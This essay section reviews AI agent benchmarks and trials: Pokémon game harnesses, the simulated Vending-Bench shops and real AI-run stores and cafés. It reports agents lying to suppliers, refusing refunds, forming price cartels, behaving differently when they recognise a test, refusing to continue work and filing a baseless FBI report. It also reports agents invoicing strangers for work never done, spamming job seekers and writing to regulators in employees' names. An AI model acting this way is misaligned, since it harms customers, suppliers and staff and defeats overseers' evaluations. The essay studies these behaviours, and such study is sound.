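Joel Zhang, who runs the Gemini stream, removed the hand-built parts of Gemini's harness more gradually, as *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes. For Pokémon Blue, he wrote the route planner and the boulder-puzzle helper himself. For Yellow Legacy, a modified version of Pokémon Yellow that Gemini finished in August 2025, he removed them and gave the model general tools for running code and creating its own helpers. Gemini then wrote its own pathfinders and battle planners.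 In Pokémon Crystal, it solved a puzzle with several switches by writing out a table of their possible positions.

This was less help in that no person had solved part of the game in advance. But the ability to run code is also powerful help, and Zhang still repaired the harness between runs. The tools could also set the model back. In Yellow Legacy, Gemini deleted a menu tool, replaced it with one that the harness could not run properly, and wrote in its notes that it should trust the new tool. It was stuck for 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours.

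Karten, Zhang and colleagues then tested how much help Gemini needs to play Pokémon Emerald up to the third Gym Leader. Their minimal harness gave the model a screenshot, a text map of the surroundings, the buttons and a general instruction, but no notes or helpers. In the other setup, the model also reviewed its recent play at intervals and rewrote its own instructions, helpers, routines and notes. They ran each combination at least three times, for 24 hours each time.

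| Model | Minimal harness | Self-built harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% of milestones, $215 | 100%, $130 |
| Gemini Flash | 77%, $30 | 80%, $42 (continuing from an earlier run's harness) |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 20%, $11 | 3–13%, similar or higher cost |

The strongest model hardly needed the extra software to make progress, though using it saved money. The weakest model did worse with the software, presumably because a model has to be fairly capable to write useful tools for itself.

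The minimal harness still helped the model, so the difference between the 98 percent and the earlier result of about 0 percent on the same game can't all be credited to the newer model. The harness's text map came from the game's memory and extended slightly beyond the edge of the screen, so the model did not have to work out from the picture where it could walk. The game also advanced only when the model acted. Both make the task much easier for a model that reads images poorly and responds slowly.

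### Fable 5 and the memorised map

In June 2026, Anthropic removed the text map as well when it ran Claude Fable 5 on FireRed. Anthropic wrote that the model won without maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game, whereas earlier Claude models had struggled even with such tools. It did not publish the harness, the cost, or the number of attempts or steps.

The blogger qingze tried to reproduce the result in July with a harness of about 800 lines of code. At each turn Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns the model summarised its recent history, and the harness discarded the rest. The game was a Chinese fan translation. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40, and was on the road to Mt. Moon when the run ended at 2,000 turns.

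This makes Anthropic's claim more credible but doesn't confirm the full playthrough. qingze estimates that finishing would take tens of thousands of turns and cost a few thousand dollars, because 2,000 turns moved the in-game clock by about 19 minutes and people need about 25 hours to finish. Those figures imply about 158,000 turns and $5,800. qingze also says the game kept running while the model was thinking, but the session lasted almost seven hours, so the game probably paused during that time. Pausing matters little in a turn-based game, but it makes the test easier than the version of VideoGameBench that never pauses.

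qingze was ready to report a success before reading the model's reasoning, which showed that it was following a story it already knew. Besides naming an item long before it appeared, Fable 5 predicted which creature its rival would choose and recognised a minor trainer by his opening line. It read Chinese place names on the screen and wrote the English ones in its notes. qingze's instructions had told it not to rely on its memory of Pokémon.

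For comparison, qingze ran the same model and harness on a Chinese version of Crystal. Fable 5 identified roughly where to go but failed to get past the first road in 763 turns, including three starts from the beginning. In FireRed, it had crossed the first road in both directions and visited two towns by turn 278. qingze concludes that the model plays well where it remembers the details. That is plausible, but one failed run is weak evidence. The model recognized that ledges blocked its way and searched along them for a gap, so it may have failed because it didn't see the gap.

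*SpeedrunBench* includes a larger test of memorisation, which pairs Pokémon with Tuxemon, an open-source game of the same type that probably appears much less often in training data. Ten models received a recording of button presses that reached the first gym and had 200 turns to make it faster. Every model produced at least one faster version on Pokémon, but four never produced a version that reached the gym on Tuxemon. These failures are some evidence that familiarity helps, although Tuxemon recordings may just be harder to edit. The correlation between the models' rankings on the two games, −0.18, is weaker evidence because no model improved the Pokémon recording by more than 1 percent, so tiny differences decided that ranking.

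### How much of the speed-up comes from the models

Two Gemini comparisons suggest, as a rough estimate, that a newer model saved more than a better harness did. On Emerald, running Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $215 with the minimal harness and $130 with the one it built for itself, about 40 percent less. Karten, Zhang and colleagues compared two generations of Gemini on Crystal with the same harness. Gemini 3 Pro reached similar early milestones in about half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro and used about 60 percent fewer tokens.

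A single obstacle could change that result. At a lighthouse in Crystal, both models saw pits in the floor. Gemini 3 Pro avoided them until it ran out of safer ideas, then stepped into one, which was the way forward. Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in a loop of false assumptions and had used 16,403 turns by the time it won the Fog Badge. The harness effect also depends on the baseline. The minimal harness on Emerald already supplied the map, which was probably the most valuable help for the models of 2025.

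The estimate can still indicate roughly how much of the streams' speedup came from better models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's second run through Blue took 10 to 20 times as long as a child would need, and GPT-5.1's run through Crystal took about three times as long, so play became roughly three to seven times faster. If GPT-5.1 was as far ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro as Gemini 3 Pro was, the model would account for a factor of 2 to 2.5. Harness design, faster servers and luck would account for the rest. The studies don't support a more precise division, or attributing the whole speedup to the models.

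The shrinking harness is better evidence of progress than the speed. In May 2025 the best models barely advanced when working from screenshots, and 13 months later Fable 5 finished a whole game that way. The transient-gap reading predicts this, at least for a game whose walkthrough the model has memorised.

Help still decides the result in games that don't pause while the model thinks. In *AutoPILOT*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol play a spaceship game in real time. With an ordinary harness, each move arrived after the ship was lost. Their harness lets the model write a small program that keeps playing between its decisions, and after three losses the program won within a minute and a half. The credit is hard to divide, because the harness made up for the model's slowness but the model wrote the program.

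Nobody has yet run an early-2025 model and a late-2026 model through the same complete game, each with both a full 2025 harness and a screenshot-only one, and repeated every combination several times. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Fable 5 would be an obvious pair. Such a test would show how much better the newer model plays at each level of help, and whether the older one could have finished from screenshots with enough time and money. A Pokémon game with a redrawn map would make the test more informative, because a memorised route would lead the player the wrong way. qingze has announced a redrawn-map test, but only for Fable 5.

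## Simulated shops run many times over

Most of the Pokémon results come from single runs, but a simulated shop is much easier to repeat. Since February 2025, Andon Labs has had dozens of models run the same simulated vending-machine business, usually five or six times each. Within each version of the test, every model gets the same tools, so a better harness can't explain a rise in profits the way it could explain progress on the Pokémon livestreams.

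### The first Vending-Bench

In *Vending-Bench*, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a machine with twelve slots. It finds wholesalers through a search engine and orders by email. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about each company. Goods arrive a few days later, and the agent tells a helper to load the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent fails to pay the daily fee ten days in a row. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can store unlimited notes.

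The program uses a formula to calculate how much customers buy. GPT-4o gives each product a reference price, a normal level of daily sales, and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales react to price. Suppose people buy ten cans a day at a reference price of $2, and the elasticity is −1.5. Raising the price by 20 percent, to $2.40, cuts sales by 30 percent, to seven cans. The program then adjusts for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products, and adds some random variation. An attentive agent can work out some of these patterns from its sales. Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed that weekends were busier, but the one human participant did not.

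The score is net worth, meaning cash plus unsold stock at its purchase price. Each model had five runs.

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | – | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

In its best runs Sonnet tracked each product's stock and average sales and kept to the same routine for months, but in its worst it sold nothing. Most breakdowns began with a trivial misunderstanding about a delivery. The supplier's email gave an expected date, and the agent told its helper to restock on the morning of that date, hours before the goods came, so the helper reported an error. Instead of checking again later, as a person would have, the models looked for a deeper problem.

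In Sonnet's shortest run, the model decided after about 18 days that the business had failed and announced that it was closing. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI. It then refused to continue, although it still had $476. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and cut its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second. The goods had arrived, but Haiku had checked the storeroom only once, before they came. One o3-mini run spent about 1,300 messages typing its commands as ordinary text instead of issuing them. Few runs recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did after it began narrating its situation as a story and noticed the date on an old email.

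To test whether such breakdowns were memory failures, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which each model stopped selling with the day on which its context window filled up. The correlation across nine models was 0.167, which is close to no relationship. That number depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose average and worst results are identical, as they would be if it had been run only once. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation is 0.81. Even the higher correlation would not show that a full window causes breakdowns, because a model that uses few messages per day reaches a later date on both measures.

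Other results from the same paper support its conclusion better. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its window filled. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window than with a smaller one. A full window therefore can't be the only cause of failure, though it may contribute.

The human baseline is weak because it comes from one person with no experience of the task, who worked at it for five hours, covering 67 simulated days, and ended with $844. Sonnet's average net worth was 2.6 times as high, but part of that lead was unsold stock. In its best run, it kept ordering new goods when it could have restocked from its own storeroom. In cash alone, Sonnet and the person were about level. The person also thought bankruptcy very unlikely however often they played, whereas every model had runs that failed. By the time Andon Labs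 published the test, a model had passed the human baseline on average net worth, but none had passed it on reliability.

### A harder shop and its records

In November 2025, Andon Labs replaced the test with *Vending-Bench 2*, which keeps the $500 and the daily fee but lasts a simulated year and counts only the final bank balance. Some suppliers now overcharge or change the terms after a sale, and others go out of business. Deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. Several of these problems come from the company's experience with real shops. They make the test harder, but the agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders.

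A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, which makes this one of the longest tests of AI agents. A slide from Petersson's talk in May, recorded by AI Engineer (2026), lists this test at 2,000 turns and the others at 175 or fewer.

| Model | Release | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | $574 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | $3,839 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | $1,473 (not a record) |
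| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | $15,515 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | $16,484 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro made a profit of $74 in a year. Gemini 3 Pro, released about eight months later, ended with more than nine times as much money as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the record tripled in the following year. Opus 4.6 took the record in February, "blowing past" Gemini 3 Pro's, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The latest figure in the table comes from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon nearly two weeks before its general release, according to Franzen's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (2026).

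Andon Labs finds that the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and to buy cheaply, by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers. The models of early 2025, by contrast, became less active after about 120 days.

Some records in the table may not be real improvements. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by $245, but Andon Labs puts the margin of error at $2,094 for Opus 5 and $1,181 for Opus 4.7. Carbon's $969 lead over Astra is also smaller than Astra's margin of $1,074. The gap of more than $4,300 between Opus 5 and Astra is much less likely to be due to chance.

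The margins also limit how bad each model's worst run could have been. Suppose they are standard errors, which measure how far an average is likely to be off, and that each model had six runs. The lowest run can then be at most five margins below the average, and it is that low only if the other five are equal. Astra's worst run would then have ended with at least $10,100. If the margins are standard deviations or confidence intervals, that minimum is higher. In the first version, even Sonnet had a run that sold nothing. Astra therefore improved on the worst runs as well as the best, as the transient-gap reading predicts. For Opus 5, the same calculation allows a run as low as $700, so its reliability remains uncertain.

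### The $63,000 estimate

Andon Labs calculated what a "good" strategy could earn in a year at the new shop, rather than having a person run it. It took the most profitable product that any model had found in the first runs, a family-size bag of Doritos, and assumed that a good negotiator could get it at half the supplier's price. It then allowed about 60 days to work out the best way to stock the machine from the sales data. The result was $206 a day for the remaining 302 days, or about $62,200, which Andon Labs gives as roughly $63,000.

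No person has earned $63,000 in this shop, or tried to. Epoch AI repeats that estimate as what "a strong human strategy" could reach, and concludes that the top models achieve only a small fraction of skilled human performance. Carbon's balance is 26 percent of the estimate. The only measured human result in either version is the novice's gain of $344 in 67 days, or about $5 a day, and the estimate works out to 40 times as much per day.

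That comparison is unfair to people, because the novice was still learning and had little time for profits to build up. The $63,000 estimate may be too generous to them, because earning $206 on every one of 302 days leaves no room for the late deliveries and failed suppliers that the simulation deliberately includes. Andon Labs considers its assumptions conservative, and half price is plausible, since some models already pay about half what others pay. Still, the estimate is better treated as a target for a very good shopkeeper than as a measure of what an ordinary one would earn.

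With that target, the time left depends almost entirely on the shape of the trend. Andon Labs fitted a straight line through the record-setting models and found that the record rises by $822 a month. From Astra's release in September 2026, the remaining time is

(63,000 − 15,515) / 822 ≈ 58 months,

or nearly five years, which puts a model at the target in the middle of 2031.

The alternative is to assume that balances grow by the same percentage each month. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Astra, the record multiplied by 2.83 in about nine and a half months, or 11.6 percent a month. Reaching $63,000 requires a further factor of 4.06, which takes

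ln(4.06) / ln(1.116) ≈ 13 months,

so a model would get there in the autumn of 2027.

The straight line fits well, with an R² of 0.95, meaning that it accounts for 95 percent of the variation among the records. But that is weaker support than it sounds, because there have been only a few records, and a gentle curve through so few points can look much like a line. The records fall between the two assumptions of constant percentage growth and constant dollar growth. The record grew by about a third each month from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, and percentage growth has slowed a lot since then. Over the same two periods, the monthly gain in dollars rose from about $630 to about $1,060.

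The faster forecast also depends on where the measurement stops. If it stops with Opus 5 in July instead of Astra, released six weeks later in September, growth is about 9 percent a month and the forecast date for reaching the target is more than five months later, in March 2028.

Carbon's result slightly favours the slower path, the straight line. Drawn from Astra's score, that line would have reached about $17,400 by 10 November, while constant growth would have reached about $19,800. Carbon fell short of both. But this is weak evidence, because Carbon is only one model, its score is within the margin of error of its predecessor's, and records tend to come in jumps. The two paths will be easier to tell apart by March 2027, when they would reach about $20,400 and $30,000, a difference several times larger than the usual margins of error.

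The forecast also depends on the target, which is uncertain. If a good human shopkeeper would earn $31,500, half the estimate, a straight-line trend would reach that level about 19 months after September 2026, and constant growth would reach it in less than seven. Paying a few experienced people to run the shop for a simulated year would therefore improve the forecast at least as much as testing another model.

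Other developers' models on the leaderboard are improving at similar speeds, so the gains don't come from just one developer training for shopkeeping. The best Chinese models trail Western ones by about 111 days, but their scores are rising by $1,047 a month, and Andon Labs projects that they will catch up in October 2027. The scores of xAI's models rose from $35 for Grok 4.3 to $10,537 for Grok 4.7.

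### Newer models that earned less

A chart of records leaves out releases that didn't set one. Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 all earned less than Opus 4.7 did in April 2026, and Opus 5's small gain could be chance. Claude models therefore made no clear progress in this shop for almost seven months. Models from OpenAI and Google set the later records.

The first surprise was Opus 4.8, whose mistakes Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares to those of much worse models. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for an overpriced "membership". It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, often left the vending machine mostly empty, and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

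Andon Labs suspected that Opus 4.8 was thinking too much. When the context window fills up, an agent's harness summarises older text, which loses details each time. This is called compaction. At the "Max" reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, which led to more than twice as many compactions. At the lower "High" setting, it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. This is better evidence about memory than the correlation in the first paper, because only the reasoning setting changed.

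The extra reasoning may also have hurt by raising the agent's costs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent's instructions set a charge of $100 for every million tokens it writes. The charge comes out of the account balance used to score the agent, so longer reasoning directly reduces that balance.

This explanation does not apply to Fable 5, released twelve days later. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 earned much less than Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting, and that its earnings varied little between settings. Its successor, Fable 5.1, averaged $5,422, slightly less than Gemini 3 Pro had earned ten months earlier.

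Opus 5.5's decline is less certain. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it averaged $9,235 over six runs, about $1,950 less than Opus 5. That difference is within Opus 5's margin of error, so Opus 5.5 may be no worse at running the shop, though it is hard to find any improvement in the figures.

### A model that suspects a test

Fable 5.2 earned $9,628 in November 2026, which put it twelfth. 新智元 reports that the model recognised it was in a test and remembered details from the paper about the test. It correctly recalled that every product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a level of base sales, the three values described in the first paper. When a supplier went out of business, the model suspected a trap. It treated customer complaints as test questions and wondered whether its trading partners were fake.

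It also ran the shop too cautiously. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid about 40 percent more than necessary for the same goods. Its memory was also poor, and Andon Labs attributes only part of the low score to risk aversion.

The buying price alone probably does not explain the rest of the gap between Fable 5.2 and Carbon. For a hypothetical can that sells for $2.50, paying $1.40 instead of $1.00 cuts the profit from $1.50 to $1.10, or about 27 percent, but Fable 5.2's balance was 42 percent below Carbon's. Despite its suspicions, Fable 5.2 earned $4,200 more than its direct predecessor, Fable 5.1.

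A separate experiment supports the idea that Fable 5.2 acts differently when it notices a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent of runs, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment measured cheating rather than business sense, covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative.

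Anthropic's own audits provide similar evidence. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites audits in which a model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to an actual choice in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a model released alongside Fable 5.2, and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report how the awareness changed those choices.

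Knowing that the shop is simulated could raise or lower a model's score. Fable 5.2 became wary, whereas Fable 5 had reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". A suspicious model may therefore earn less than it would in a business it believed was real, and a high score may come partly from conduct the model would avoid in such a business. Knowing the test helps less here than a walkthrough does in Pokémon, since a model that knows products have an elasticity still does not know its value. But simulated profits become harder to interpret as models learn more about published tests.

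### How much dishonesty contributes to the profits

Many of the models that do better at running shops also behave badly. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context window at the time or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, the models with the most detailed records compare as follows.

| Model | Average balance, alone | Conduct |
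|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | invented rival quotes, paid few refunds, joined price cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
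| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | quoted real prices |

Astra earned more than any other model in the table without lying, so a high score doesn't require dishonesty. Dishonesty also can't explain the last jump in the record before Carbon, when Astra, which was honest, overtook Opus 5, which was not. GPT-6 Sol lied and earned slightly less than Astra, but its computing fees were $104 a run, compared with $810 for Astra.

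Lying can still save an agent money. Opus 5.5 was paying a supplier $1.35 per soda and asked for a discount to $1.00, which the supplier refused. It then told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price, saving it 26 percent on every can. The second supplier might have agreed to an honest request, though the first had refused one. Over a year of orders, savings of this size could add up to thousands of dollars. On another occasion, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its former distributor's prices.

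The profit from refusing refunds is harder to judge. Opus 5 refunded customers only $8.54 in total across six competitive games, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. How much it saved by refusing depends on how much customers were owed and whether refused customers buy less afterwards. If the simulated customers come back regardless, the agent loses no sales by refusing, which would make the tactic more profitable than it is for a real shop with regular customers.

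Price-fixing occurs in Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several agents run machines at the same location. It can't have raised any of the balances in the tables, because those agents ran alone and had no competitors to fix prices with. Customers in Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so agents can easily undercut each other until nobody earns much, unless they agree on prices. In one game Opus 4.8 reached such a deal and raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent. It wrote in its reasoning that the deal was collusion and that the simulation did not forbid it.

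A cartel raises the profits of every member who keeps to it. Membership alone doesn't help one member beat the others, but breaking the cartel at the right moment might. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games and broke 11 truces, while its GPT rival broke two and Kimi broke one. TechRepublic notes that Opus 5 had recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels.

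Collusion does not guarantee success. Fable 5 was the only model to start cartels in its five Arena games, yet it finished behind Opus 4.8, which accepted some invitations to collude, and GPT-5.5, which never did. In other simulations, Andon Labs saw Fable 5 form cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a difference that large would appear about one time in ten even if both models were equally likely to form cartels.

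The later Arena results fit the same pattern. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Over four games it averaged $8,094, about the same as Grok 4.7's $7,930. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and averaged $10,530. Neither Grok nor GPT-6 Sol colluded, so the ranking came from buying and selling, including whatever money they saved by lying to suppliers.

Opus 4.8's profits fell sharply, probably more because of ordinary mistakes than honesty, though it is still the best evidence that honesty costs money. Andon Labs found none of the deception that recent Claude models had shown, apart from some price-fixing. A reluctance to bluff might explain why Opus 4.8 paid suppliers twice as much as Opus 4.7, but not why it fell for scams, left the machine empty, or did better with less reasoning.

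*AutoVend* notes that final balances do little to explain why an agent succeeds. The models compared so far differ in skill as well as honesty, so their balances can't be used to measure how much lying affects earnings. Running one model repeatedly with and without a strict instruction to be truthful would give a much better estimate. GPT-6 Sol would be a good candidate, since it lies, earns nearly as much as Astra and is cheap to run. The other approach is to let suppliers check the quotes an agent cites and refuse to deal with it after a lie, as real wholesalers can.

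## Real shops run by AI agents

Customers always turn up in Vending-Bench, but a real shop may get none, and any it does get can haggle, lie or ask for goods it has never sold. Andon Labs and others have let agents run real businesses since the spring of 2025. A shop in Anthropic's office went from losses to mostly profitable weeks in about nine months. The more ambitious businesses that followed have either lost money or reported only their sales.

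### Project Vend's two phases

According to The Decoder, the chart of the office shop's early losses covers 13 March to 17 April 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase with newer models and a largely rebuilt harness.

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4, later Sonnet 4.5 |
| Agents | one shopkeeper | a shopkeeper, a CEO and a designer of T-shirts and other merchandise |
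| Tools | web search, email, notes, Slack, control of prices | the same, plus a customer database, a web browser, payment links, reminders and a constant display of what each item had cost |
| Procedures | general instructions | check the price and delivery time before answering a request |
| Human help | Andon Labs restocked the shop and acted as its wholesaler | people stocked the shelves, approved purchases and sorted out trouble with customers |
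| Places | San Francisco | San Francisco (two machines), New York, London |
| Result | lost money | few weeks with a loss |

The profit came late and was probably small. Andon Labs reported in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in. By December, weeks with a loss had become rare, but Anthropic conceded that the shop still couldn't reliably make money on its most popular items. In one message, the CEO agent reported third-quarter revenue so far of $2,649.20, against a target of $15,000. It gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

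Anthropic changed the model and the harness together, so no measurement separates their effects, but the individual mistakes give some clues. In phase one, the agent sold metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. In phase two, it could always see the cost, and its instructions required it to check before replying. Anthropic lists these required checks among its most effective changes. The phase-one agent also told customers for a time to pay into an account that did not exist, a mistake that ready-made payment links make much less likely. Human shopkeepers use price lists and checklists too, so this kind of help is closer to a notebook in Pokémon than to a route planner.

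In phase one, Anthropic saw the agent announce an end to discount codes, then offer them again within days. Better instructions reduced the problem in phase two, but customers had also grown tired of asking for discounts, so some of the improvement didn't come from the model or its tools.

The CEO agent probably did not help. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and the shop gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the CEO approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses, much as the critic in some Pokémon harnesses adopted the main model's mistakes. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic changed their instructions. The merchandise agent did better, which Anthropic attributes partly to its separate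 role. It even made money on some metal cubes, helped by a laser etching machine that Andon Labs had bought.

The newer models probably helped most with routine trade. Anthropic found them much better at sourcing goods, setting prices and completing sales with honest customers. Sonnet 4.5's record in the simulation, set without extra tools, supports this. But newer models were still easy to fool. The shopkeeper and the CEO were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 American law forbids. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper offered an employee a job as a guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also believed an unsupported claim about a vote on the CEO's name and announced that a staff member had been elected CEO.

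Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training models to be helpful, which leads them to make decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Neither an inventory system nor a modest gain in general ability would remove that tendency. Most likely, tools and rules fixed most of the bookkeeping errors and newer models made ordinary sales more dependable, but the agents remained gullible. Running Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a few weeks with the phase-two tools would have tested this cheaply.

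### The newsroom machine

By late 2025, Anthropic's employees had largely stopped trying to trick the shopkeeper, so the company let Wall Street Journal reporters try both the phase-one and phase-two setups. According to Tangermann, in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the newsroom machine started with $1,000 and had its own CEO agent. It ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the machine went bankrupt after reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock.

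Andon Labs describes the office machine very differently. Fortune (2026) quotes its co-founder Lukas Petersson as saying that after six months the machine was doing so well that it became a bit boring. After a year, he said, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." His company builds such agents, and the remark came without a profit figure. Fortune also writes that the agent ran the business with no human input, but as late as December 2025 Anthropic said its agents needed a great deal of human support, including help getting out of awkward situations with customers.

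Both descriptions can still be roughly true, because the customers were so different. Most of the office's customers eventually just wanted snacks, and Anthropic had had months to improve the instructions in response to their earlier tricks. The reporters were new and had come to find weaknesses. Anthropic chose the newsroom because it was a hostile setting outside its control.

The newsroom result is therefore a poor estimate of what a machine would earn in an ordinary workplace, but it matters to anyone who wants to leave one unattended. A machine that made $20 a week would need 50 weeks to earn back a single loss of $1,000, so its owner would have to be confident that such customers were rare, or have somebody watch it.

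### A store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop, Andon Market, on a three-year lease in San Francisco. An AI agent called Luna received $100,000, a corporate card and the task of setting up the store. Luna's duties include choosing and pricing products, according to Retail Customer Experience. Luna told Sherwood News that it runs on Claude and uses ordinary business software for payments and staff records. Human clerks do the physical work.

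By September, Luna had $60,000 left, and Slashdot quotes the local news site SFGATE as reporting that revenue was far below the cost of running the model. The balance had fallen by about $8,000 a month, and at that rate the rest would run out by spring 2027. This rate is only a rough guide to how the store trades, because some of the $40,000 spent probably went on one-time purchases of opening stock and fittings, and the balance may leave out rent, wages or computing that Andon Labs pays for separately.

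The store's main problem was a lack of customers. SFGATE's reporter found it empty on a sunny weekday afternoon, despite a good location for foot traffic. It sold board games, soap dispensers, an odd selection of paperbacks and a few snacks. The reporter had to pick up a telephone to order a soda called Olipop from Luna, which replied that the shop did not sell lollipops. On another day, two people came in during a clerk's first hour and left with free pins and stickers.

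That clerk, Felix Carson, told IEEE Spectrum that he almost seemed to be running the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". Luna handled deliveries and suppliers. It also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asked Carson to remove it, much as models playing Pokémon misread objects on the screen. Carson sometimes ignored instructions to check the back room because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. He still called Luna a "decent manager", mainly because it was flexible about time off. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* also describes a loss-making store with contented staff.

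In August, Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. According to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), Luna warned the worker repeatedly before recommending dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the decision. The decision was easy to defend, but the forgotten policy suggests that keeping notes does not help an agent much if it doesn't check them.

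It is unclear whether the store was ever meant to make money. AI Directory reports that Andon Labs calls it a controlled experiment and does not expect a profit, though there was no human-run shop beside it for comparison. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no purpose in it except marketing for the company. An owner who needed the income might also have closed the store, or overruled Luna's choice of stock, long before $40,000 was gone.

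The Stockholm café, run by an agent called Mona, attracted more business. It took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,659) in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. That is about $330 a day before ingredients, rent and staff, so it doesn't show that the café made a profit. Opening weeks are also unusual, especially for a café that people may visit because an AI runs it.

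Mona made purchasing mistakes because it didn't know what a kitchen can do. In Andon Labs' account, quoted by Willison (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. To avoid the problem of fresh tomatoes spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". More seriously, Mona wrote to city regulators in the names of two employees.

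### Businesses started from nothing

The earlier shops came with premises, and the ones in offices had customers nearby. In the summer of 2026, the testing company Bottleneck Labs gave GPT-5.6 Sol a small iPhone app to promote for 24 hours. The company's *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports five more users, no new revenue and a loss of $447. The cash balance fell by only $99.50, so most of the loss was probably computing costs.

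A larger test followed in September. According to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None of them brought in any revenue. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done, and the testers cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the three days, and one slept for over 40 hours straight.

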